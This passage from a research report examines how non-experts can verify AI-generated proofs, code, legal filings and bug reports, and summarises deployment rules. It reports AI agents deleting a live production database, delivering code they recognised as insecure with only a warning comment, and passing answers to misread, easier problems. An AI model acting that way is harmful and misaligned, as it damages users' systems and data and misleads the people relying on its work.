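Lean would catch these gaps, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three Lean versions of the standard theorem that, roughly, an unbroken curve over a closed, finite range has a highest point. The first version is faithful. The second omits the condition that the range contains at least one point, which makes the theorem false, so Lean would reject any attempted proof. The third reverses the order of two phrases, so it means only that for every point on the curve there is a point at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and a non-expert would believe they had proved the original theorem.

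Among answers that pass an AI verifier, those that misread the question can outnumber real solutions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and its AI verifier passed 212 of the answers as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how mathematicians graded the 200 that they could clearly mark right or wrong.

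| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

If Lean had checked all 200 answers using the agent's reading of each problem, it would have rejected the 137 flawed ones and accepted 63. But 50 of those 63 (79%) would still have answered the wrong question. Usually the agent had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions, and better instructions could fix that. Some of the problems were themselves faulty. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated it, and the team learned this only by consulting outside experts.

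The proportion was probably so high because a misreading often makes a problem easier. An agent that tries hundreds of hard problems will solve few of them as intended but many of those it has accidentally made easy. Non-experts may face the same effect in other fields, where an AI that completes a difficult job surprisingly quickly may have done a simpler one.

AI may already be good at translating clear mathematical statements into formal language. In *M2F* (2026), a project that turns mathematical texts into Lean, a human expert checked every textbook theorem used as a proof target against its source and found none that needed correcting. The project still doesn't let AI reviewers approve statements, because the reviewers may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements. Textbook theorems are also clearer than most open problems. Even so, *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a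 test of such translation, flags 18 of its 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context.

Checking the statements can also take longer than producing the proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean also doesn't show whether a result is new. In 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

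### Formal checks on answers about code

Few non-experts need a theorem proved, but similar methods can check some of what an AI says about software. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had an AI answer a question about a program and then restate its reasoning as simple logical facts, such as that line 5 uses a certain value. An ordinary program without AI then checked whether the conclusion followed from those facts.

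The researchers first tried this on 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. The AI explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 36 of those 88 (about 41%), covering 13 of the 20 bugs, and none of the invalid ones. A non-expert could therefore have trusted the checker's approval, but most of the valid explanations did not receive it.

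In a second test, the AI classified 20 pairs of code by whether both pieces did the same thing, and got 8 wrong. The checker caught six of these mistakes but also rejected three right answers. Of the 11 answers it accepted, 2 were wrong, which lowered the error rate from 40% to 18%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the checker labelled 17 of the 20 pairs "different". Labelling every pair "different" would have caught the same six mistakes, but rejected six right answers instead of three.

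The method also leaves two gaps. Sistla and colleagues checked that the conclusion followed from the AI's claims about the code, but not that those claims were true. The user also has to supply the condition to check. That is straightforward for a standard type of bug, but a shop owner can't easily express "this app is ready for customers" as a logical condition.

### Tests written by the same model

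A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a delivery calculator might check that sending a 2 kg domestic parcel costs £5. Passing the test shows that the program handles that parcel correctly, but even a thousand more tests on domestic parcels would leave overseas deliveries unchecked.

Programs can pass tests that check whether they work and still be insecure. Andročec (*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, 2026) cites a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues in which a coding agent produced working solutions to 61% of 200 realistic tasks, but secure ones to only 10.5%. More than four in five of the working solutions were therefore insecure. In another benchmark he cites, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly.

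The tests are even weaker evidence if the same model wrote both them and the code. Suppose that 20% of programs are wrong, half because of slips and half because the model misunderstood the request. If the tests catch 80% of both kinds of error, about 5% of the programs that pass are wrong. If the tests are based on the same misunderstandings, they still catch 80% of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, and about 13% of the programs that pass are wrong. More tests based on the same misunderstandings wouldn't catch them either.

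Some evidence from mathematics suggests that models have trouble judging their own work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader built on OpenAI's o3. The grader misgraded 28.9% of o3's own solutions, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two sets of solutions. The o3 solutions may have been harder to grade, and the result may not apply to code, which differs from proofs.

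The remedy is to get the expected results from a source other than the model, such as the month the accountant reconciled by hand. A person with no knowledge of the field and no old records can check the program only against results the model supplied.

### Standard security instructions

Andročec tested whether adding standard security instructions to a prompt makes the resulting software more secure. He had Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, build six web applications, including a blog, a small shop and an administrator's dashboard. It built each one twice, using the same prompt but adding a list of general security requirements to the end the second time. The list was the same for all six applications and did not indicate where any particular one might be weak.

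| Confirmed security findings | Plain prompt | With security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 0 |
| High | 11 | 0 |
| All levels of severity | 51 | 24 |

With the added instructions, the number of findings fell by more than half overall and fell in all six applications. Andročec generated each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance, and he rated the severity of the flaws himself. But if the instructions had made no difference, the chance of all six applications improving would have been less than 1 in 64, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

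Shorter instructions may not be enough to make code secure. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, adding hints about possible vulnerabilities hardly improved security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) concludes that better prompts reduce the risks without eliminating them, and that agents often recognise a security risk but still deliver insecure code.

Automatic scanners are a useful addition, but they missed the worst flaw in Andročec's study, which only testing by hand revealed. One application identified logged-in users by digital tokens signed with a secret key. The model had written the key into the program, so anyone who learned it could forge a token and take over any account. Together, the scanners found 64 of the 75 confirmed problems, but their most serious alert was a false alarm. A non-expert relying on them might have spent time on a problem that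 didn't exist and then launched the application with its worst flaw still in place.

### AI reviewers

Many people ask an AI to check the work. Price and Barreto routinely feed ChatGPT's proofs back to it and have it try again until they get a reply that the proof looks correct. Castelvecchi reports that such checks can be useful, but that models still miss many errors and flag some that don't exist. Repeated revision can also make software less secure. Andročec cites an experiment in which five rounds of AI refinement increased critical security flaws by 37.6%, though another study he cites found that having a model critique and revise its code usually helped.

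The Ramanujan Challenge provides unusually good data on AI review. Three models graded the 137 proofs with and without a structured procedure. None was its developer's strongest model. The procedure involved running the accompanying code, summarising the code and the proof separately, and looking for conflicts between them. The table gives the pooled results, counting partial proofs as flawed.

| Result for written proofs | AI reviewer alone | With structured procedure |
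|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs passed as correct | 12% | 8% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 28% | 36% |
| Flawed share of the proofs passed | 20% | 16% |

These AI reviewers caught far more of the flaws than most people did in the studies of human checking. They reduced the share of flawed proofs from 61% to 20%, but also rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones. The figures depend on human verdicts, and only one person judged each proof.

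The models were much worse at judging whether the accompanying code, including any Lean code, verified the whole result. Working alone, they passed about 30% of the incomplete or faulty code as correct. Only 25 of the 120 sets of code were correct, so more than half of the sets the models passed must have been incomplete or faulty. The organisers evaluated four Lean submissions on one conjecture, and two of them did not formalise the right theorem.

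An AI reviewer's approval is also less reliable on harder tasks, because more of the work it reviews is flawed. If 95% of the proofs given to the AI reviewers in the table were flawed, about three quarters of the proofs they passed would be flawed. This may help explain why Google DeepMind's verifier passed so many bad answers to open problems. A non-expert who gives a model work far beyond its ability should therefore expect an AI reviewer to approve many mistakes, even if it does well on routine work.

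### Non-experts judging a debate between AIs

A non-expert can ask two AIs to argue opposite sides and then decide between them, instead of asking one AI for a verdict. Each AI is meant to point out weaknesses in the other's case that the non-expert would have missed. Researchers compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared AI debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one side. Members of the public judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. When the single adviser argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people who started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Debate led to significantly higher accuracy than consultancy, and people's confidence matched their accuracy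 better with debate.

A later experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), also found that debate significantly improved people's accuracy. Debate corrected far more false beliefs than it created, and the benefit seemed to carry over to related topics. A single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. When weaker AI models judged instead of people, debate sometimes improved the models' accuracy and sometimes reduced it, so leaving the final decision to a weaker model would be risky.

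These results suggest that a non-expert should ask for the best case against an answer as well as the case for it. But they may not carry over to code or data analysis, because most people know something about COVID-19, and in a debate over whether a claim is true, one side always argues for the right answer. If two AIs reviewing the accountant's script share its false assumption about payment dates, neither will point it out to the judge.

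### Work that has no automatic check

All these checks work best when someone can say in advance what a correct result would look like. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives creative writing and designing scientific experiments as examples of work that is hard for a program to verify. A computer can confirm that an experiment's statistics are correct, but whether the experiment measures the right thing depends on what the researcher wants to learn and what could mislead them.

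Much of the work that non-experts give to AI can't be fully checked automatically. No test can establish that an article has the right tone for IG's customers, or that a market analysis has considered every worthwhile option. A chatbot can check its advice against medical guidelines, but a program can't detect that a patient forgot to say how suddenly a headache began. AI reviewers and debates can still raise useful objections, but the non-expert has to decide which are right.

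Events eventually show whether some of this work was right. A shop owner who orders stock based on an AI's sales forecast will find out within months whether the forecast was accurate. But one good season may be luck, and a bad one may have other causes, so the owner might need several years of forecasts to learn how far to trust the next one.

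## What happens when unreviewed work is put to use

A shop owner may wait months to learn that a forecast was wrong, but some unreviewed work leaves a public record much sooner. Anyone can inspect an open-source program, judges explain in writing why they rejected a document, and some software projects publish what became of the bug reports they received. These records show how AI-written work turns out in practice. But a count of failures doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of uses, and many of the people responsible were professionals rather than non-experts.

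### Security flaws in live applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* provides the broadest evidence on software, an audit of 200 applications that were live on the internet. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces left by the AI tools Claude Code and Lovable (a platform that builds applications from written descriptions). To count as vibe-coded, a project had to begin with AI-written code, and the AI had to have written at least 90% of its lines and made at least 90% of its commits (saved sets of changes).

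| Stage of selection | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Documented applications within set size limits | 38,078 |
| At least 90% AI-written, from the first commit | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
| Live, with a working public link | 984 |
| Chosen at random for the audit | 200 |

Two coding agents, each using two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that the AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. After another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site, 1,287 remained. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. To look for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 projects without seeing the earlier results and found none.

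Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw (95% confidence interval roughly 86% to 94%). Those 182 had a median of six flaws each. The researchers rated 66% of the flaws as high-severity or critical. The most common kind, found in 64% of applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't be able to.

Someone trying out the application would not notice many of these flaws. One login page looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking the password. The code included a comment to add the check later, but nobody did. An owner who tested the page with the right password would have thought it worked. More than half of all the flaws broke a security rule that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server.

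The 91% applies only to live, open-source web applications. About 89% of the vibe-coded projects had no working public link, and a flaw in a budget planner that runs only on its maker's laptop may harm nobody. The researchers didn't audit human-written applications in the same way, so their results can't show how much of the problem is due to AI. They also confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaws, but didn't confirm that anyone had.

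It is also unclear how many of the makers were non-experts. The selection rules depend on who wrote the code, not who gave the instructions, so they would include a professional engineer who left everything to Claude Code. The share of applications with flaws was similarly high for Claude Code and Lovable. Claude Code runs from a command line and probably attracts more technical users, so technical skill may give little protection to people who leave the code to the agent. All six applications built from a plain prompt in Andročec's twin-prompt experiment also had security flaws.

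The researchers then tested what makes such flaws more likely. They took 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent redo the job three times under each of eight set-ups. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and giving the agent security instructions cut it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its own changes (23.8%) or using a stronger model (26.2%) made little difference.

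A detailed request with technical instructions raised the figure to 45.7%. The researchers think the agent followed these instructions literally and used less judgment of its own. They deliberately left the security requirement out of the detailed requests, and a security expert would probably have included it, so the result doesn't show that experts do worse. But it is a warning to people who paste in technical instructions they don't understand. Every task was one on which an AI had already failed, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary work.

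Flaws came back in 434 runs altogether. In 90 of them, the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. A warning or comment may be enough for a programmer, but someone who doesn't read the code won't see the comment and may not understand the warning.

A growing share of vibe-coded projects include tests. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose makers described them as vibe-coded. Test files appeared in 52.8% of them and in 57.0% of a control group of similar age, activity and popularity, but this difference could be due to chance. Among the vibe-coded projects, the share with tests rose from 18% of those started in February and March 2025 to 72% of those started in October and November 2026, perhaps because agents now write tests without being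 asked.

Tests are most useful when they run automatically after every change. Only 30% of the vibe-coded projects mentioned tests in the files that control automatic checks and releases, compared with 41% of the control group. Hora and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the tests. The control group may also contain a lot of AI-written code, in which case the comparison would understate the difference between vibe-coded and hand-written projects.

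### Exposed and deleted data

In the application study, a healthcare provider's live platform left a large amount of customer information open to outsiders, and a second flaw would have let an attacker take full control of its server. In another project, the agent exported database backups into the project folder, assuming the owner would keep them out of the public copy. The owner published them, exposing people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Experienced developers routinely exclude such files, but a non-expert may not know to do so.

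The study also cites an official vulnerability record from 2025 about sites built with Lovable. Their databases had such weak access rules that people could reach other users' data without logging in. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. By early 2026, Lovable reported that its users were creating more than 100,000 applications a day. If that figure is right, even 10,000 breaches a year would affect fewer than one in 3,000 new applications. But most of those applications probably never go live, so the risk would be higher for those that do.

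Experienced people lose data too. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the software engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete, and it removed the network, the services and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and later wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but some programmers let it make more decisions on its own to save time.

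Grigorev's expertise didn't prevent the deletion, but it probably helped him find the cause and recover. Someone who had never set up a server might not have known that the live system and the duplicates were separate, or what to ask support staff for.

A series of outages at Amazon in early 2026 is harder to interpret because the company disputes the cause. According to Nolan, internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. It says an engineering team made an error, which Amazon's systems let spread further than they should have. Amazon also blamed user error for an outage at its cloud business in December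 2025. The Financial Times reported that this outage followed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool.

The two accounts may partly describe the same events. If an engineer lets an agent alter a live system and the agent does damage, one person may blame the agent and another the engineer who gave it permission. In either case, Amazon's trained staff and internal controls failed to prevent the outages. The public record doesn't show how many AI-assisted changes Amazon made without trouble, so it's impossible to tell from the outages whether such changes are riskier than others.

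Expertise should still lower the risk, since professionals were more likely than people with no programming background to say they always check AI-written code. Figures from companies that sell code checks suggest that many faults remain. Nolan reports that CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, across 470 proposed changes to open-source projects. Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who didn't. Both firms benefit if customers worry about AI-written code, and developers who use AI may write more code, so these figures are better treated as reasons to investigate than as reliable measurements.

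Independent counts evidently cover very little of what exists. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026, while the 200 audited applications alone contained 1,186 flaws. Published records also leave out insecure hobby projects with a dozen users and programs that work well.

### Invented citations in court

Courts keep better records, because a judge who finds an invented citation often says so in a written decision. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a public database. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin thinks this is not very many, "all things considered".

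Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). That is about a third of the total. The share may be a little higher in the United States, where the vendor Vaquill found a lawyer in 587 of 1,492 entries (39%) in October. The classification seems fairly reliable. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) checked 117 entries listed under American lawyers and paralegals and found one duplicate and two that involved people without a lawyer.

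These figures don't show how much more often people representing themselves file invented citations than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many documents each group writes with AI. If both groups filed the same number of AI-written documents, the rate for people representing themselves would be about twice the lawyers' rate, and if lawyers filed ten times as many, it would be about 20 times.

Lawyers are trained to look up cases, and many have paid for specialist tools, but neither guarantees that their citations are real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which AI research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. In April 2026, an American appeals court disqualified a lawyer who had used one such tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, after finding two false quotations and a source that didn't exist. The lawyer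 received no pay for the work. An expert could easily have avoided the mistake, but only by opening the source.

The number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, which at the same pace would come to about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

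$$\text{recorded cases} = n \times p \times q$$

Here *n* is the number of documents written with AI, *p* is the share containing invented material, and *q* is the share of those that a court notices and that Charlotin then finds. Between the first and third quarters, the number of recorded cases fell by 19%. If *n* rose by half and *q* stayed the same, *p* fell by about 46%, a much bigger improvement than the fall in recorded cases. But if judges grew used to the problem and mentioned it less often, the fall in *q* could account for the whole decline. Charlotin may also find more of the recent decisions later.

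Charlotin's database includes only documents in which a court discusses the use of AI in more than passing, and nearly always requires that the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits false citations that both the judge and the other side overlook, as well as well-researched documents that AI helped someone write. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge, has seen better pleadings from people without lawyers, and also a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited cases that didn't exist.

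Invented cases are also among the easiest legal errors to catch, because anyone can check whether a case exists with a free search tool. Hicks, who works for the non-profit that runs one, explains that other mistakes take more skill to find. A checker has to read a real case carefully to see whether it supports the argument, and needs a specialised database to see whether a later court overturned it. If a brief gives up a point that the client could have won, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Tests by the legal AI company Harvey, which Hicks cites, suggest that even the strongest models sometimes make such concessions. Fewer invented citations could therefore mean that AI-written arguments have improved, or only that the remaining errors are harder to see.

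Invented references in scientific papers can be counted without relying on a judge to notice them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The writers were mostly researchers working in their own fields, so this is further evidence that experts often don't check. Most of those references probably did less harm than a false citation in court, since a paper can be right even if one of its sources doesn't exist.

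### AI-written bug reports at curl

The curl project has unusually good records of AI-assisted work, because its maintainers assess every security report and publish many of the results. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a post by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Until early 2026, the project paid people who found security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one.

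In 2025, curl's maintainers received many reports that AI had written and nobody seemed to have checked. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 20 December 2025 records that twelve reports arrived in one week through HackerOne, the website that handled them, and none proved valid. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes what Stenberg tried. A form asking people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, and finally curl stopped paying rewards.

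The reports soon improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne after a short time elsewhere. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability rose back to about 15% or 16%, while the number of reports doubled. Nearly all of them now showed signs of AI. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026).

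| Reports | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, one week in December 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| All reports, one week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| One AI scanner's findings, later in 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The April figures come from Stenberg's email of 11 April 2026. Each row of the table has too few reports to measure the improvement precisely, but the table shows that even in the better period, a claim to have found a vulnerability could easily be wrong.

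Most of the rejected reports were no longer worthless, however. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports described an ordinary bug that didn't threaten security (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). If the averages cover similar periods, nearly 60% of reports identified a real bug, whether or not it threatened security. The AI scanner in the last row did better by this measure, since 36 of its other 40 findings were ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining one recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers recognised this, but someone less familiar with the code might have accepted the change.

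It's hard to say why the reports got better, because three things changed at about the same time. Curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the reason to send in dozens of guesses; it changed how it accepted reports; and the models improved. The end of payments can't be the whole explanation, since it would hardly have doubled the number of reports. Stenberg's informal poll found the same trend at dozens of other open-source projects, which also suggests that better models played a large part.

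Curl's figures are shares of the reports it received, but the share of all attempts matters most to a person using AI. The figures leave out the times someone asked a model to look for flaws, saw that the answer was wrong and sent nothing. They also don't show who the reporters were. Some were probably beginners hoping for a reward, while others were security specialists with good tools. The improvement therefore shows that AI-assisted reports got better, but not that non-experts can now produce good ones by themselves.

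### Costs that fall on other people

Even at the improved rate, someone has to examine six or seven reports to find one vulnerability. In the post that Willison quotes, Stenberg writes that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In October 2026, the project began asking people to submit all but the most serious reports in public, partly so that others could share the work. Accurate reports can take more work than bad ones, because a maintainer can close a nonsensical report in minutes but has to fix a real flaw.

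The person who sends a report does almost none of the work of assessing it. Suppose that one report in 20 is valid and each takes an hour to assess. At curl's lowest reward of $500, a report was worth an average of $25 to a sender who might have spent a minute on it, so the sender had reason to continue even with an error rate of 95%. The maintainers would have spent 20 hours to find one minor flaw.

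The same problem affects the earlier rule for when an AI is worth relying on. Under that rule, if a wrong output does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI is worth using only when its error rate is below 10%. But if eight ninths of that harm falls on other people, a user who considers only their own share will find the AI worth using at any error rate below 50%.

In court, much of the burden of unreviewed work falls on judges and opposing lawyers. Several courts told Bloomberg Government that checking whether citations are real takes time away from the dispute. Courts can order the person who filed the work to pay some of the resulting costs, but they seldom do so when that person has no lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 people without lawyers in the United States who had been ordered to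 pay over their use of AI. The largest order was for more than $66,000 in the other side's legal fees. Charlotin cautions that invented citations are often only one of several reasons for a penalty, and that many of these people also bring vexatious cases.

Inside companies, the work of fixing AI output tends to fall on senior staff. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. The juniors may have had less to fix, or may have missed faults that someone else repaired later. One engineer in London told Nolan that less technical colleagues had used AI to build software that often broke, and that the time saved by having lower-paid staff write it was lost when a far better-paid engineer had to fix it.

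## What the evidence implies for guidance on deployment

When people pass on unreviewed work, someone else often bears the consequences of its mistakes, which is one reason to have rules about who must check it. The main rules cover decisions about other people's health, money, jobs and legal rights. They give much less guidance on ordinary software and data analysis, or on people using AI for themselves.

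### Current rules and official advice

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in certain fields, such as employment and education, and those in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that supply the systems, must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

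Article 26 doesn't define the necessary competence. An employer could take it to mean knowing how to operate the system, but IG's technologists were good with AI tools and still made marketing copy worse. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

These duties also don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. For the listed fields, the date moved from 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's timeline. The same timeline gives 2 August 2028 for regulated products,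 which EY says include medical devices. Even after these dates, someone who asks a chatbot about their own tax bill will have no duties under Article 26, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already sets requirements for using Claude in 11 high-risk areas, including legal, medical and financial advice and decisions about jobs, loans and housing. A qualified person with the authority to change Claude's recommendation must review it before anyone passes it on as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs enough training or experience in the field to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The user must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. An earlier update limited these requirements to output that reached consumers, but the current policy does not.

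Anthropic's definition rules out a non-expert as the reviewer. The policy exempts from review certain decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. It also exempts general information, internal drafts and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment without human review. They don't specify what the reviewer must know, so on the wording alone, someone with no training in the field could do the review.

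Neither policy does much for people who use AI on their own problems. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, quoted by the law firm Baker Donelson, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without professional involvement, but didn't specify who was advising whom. The new wording about tools for other people makes it clearer that users may ask ChatGPT about their own illness or lawsuit. Anthropic's requirements also seem to concern advice that a user gives to others. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, which discusses OpenAI's earlier wording, describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users, but that shift doesn't help users recognise errors.

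Neither company lists ordinary software as a high-risk area, so neither policy specifically requires an expert to review an AI-written website before it starts collecting customers' addresses. Government cybersecurity agencies have published advice on this, but it is voluntary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) is for anyone in an organisation who uses or oversees vibe coding. It says that people with limited programming experience can now build projects, but that secure, reliable code still takes technical expertise. It recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises, so a prototype that uses no sensitive data needs less than a login system that handles personal information.

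The Canadian guidance also warns that models tend to agree with their users, so an AI's approval of a decision doesn't show that the decision is right. It suggests asking neutral questions. For instance, "How could someone get into this account without the password?" is better than "This login page is secure, isn't it?"

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said vibe coding currently poses an "intolerable risk" for many organisations, Computer Weekly reports. The agency considers AI-written code potentially unreliable, hard to maintain and prone to security flaws, according to The Record. But its head, Richard Horne, also sees a "huge opportunity", because hand-written software is "consistently vulnerable" too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

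Six agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Canadian version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), says that agents can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". A non-expert can usually tell whether a task is repetitive, but judging whether it is low-risk may take expertise.

### Four questions for deciding on oversight

Non-experts can get a reasonable idea of the risk by asking four questions:

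- What would a wrong output cost, and who would pay?
- Could the user undo the damage?
- Does the user have a check that doesn't need domain expertise?
- How far is the task from what the user knows?

Guidance on deployment should consider the harm from the worst plausible error, including harm to people other than the user. Looking only at the average can obscure a few disastrous errors, as it would with the twenty statistical scripts.

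Damage is easy to undo only if someone notices it in time. A company can correct a wrong sales forecast in a minute, but the correction comes too late if nobody spots the mistake until the stock arrives. An unnoticed error can therefore be permanent in practice, even when the user has kept a backup.

A useful check has to be independent of the AI and cover the faults that would do the most damage. For example, a thousand successful bookings on a website don't show whether strangers can read the customer list.

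The further a task is from what users know, the less reliable their own opinion of the tool's output is. An accountant who thinks a reconciliation looks wrong has good reason to investigate, but the same accountant's impression that a login system looks fine is very weak evidence that the code is sound.

If a mistake would affect only the user, do little harm, and be something the user could undo, nobody else needs to check the work. If a mistake could seriously harm other people or cause permanent damage, an expert should review the work first, unless an automatic check can rule out that kind of mistake. For work between these extremes, a good independent check can replace an expert, and people can rely more on their own judgment when the task is close to their field.

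| | Personal spreadsheet script | Public web application with customer data | Clinic's dose calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A little of the user's time or money | Customers' privacy and the owner's business | Patients' health |
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, with the original files | Not once someone has copied the data | Often not |
| Check without domain expertise | Compare totals with the bank's figures | Good for features, poor for security | Compare with doses a pharmacist has worked out, for those cases only |
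| Distance from what the user knows | Small | Large for security | Small for doses, large for software |
| Oversight needed | None | Security review before launch and after major changes | Pharmacist and software engineer before any use |

### A personal spreadsheet script

Suppose someone asks an AI for a script that combines a year of bank statements and adds up their spending on food, travel and bills. They know roughly what they spend, and they can check the result without reading the code. The opening balance, plus money in, minus money out, should equal the closing balance. If the script skipped 13 payments because it couldn't read the dates, the figures won't match.

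This check won't reveal a train ticket that the script has counted as food, but as long as the script works on copies of the statements, the worst likely result is a wasted afternoon. Requiring an expert to review the script would cost more than it could save.

The answer changes if the person uses the totals in a tax return, or lets an agent move and delete the original files. It also changes if other people start to depend on the script. That can happen without anyone deciding it should, for example when a colleague asks for a copy and uses it for the whole team's expenses. An employer could let staff write any script they like for their own use, but ask them to register it as soon as a second person relies on it.

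### A public web application with customer data

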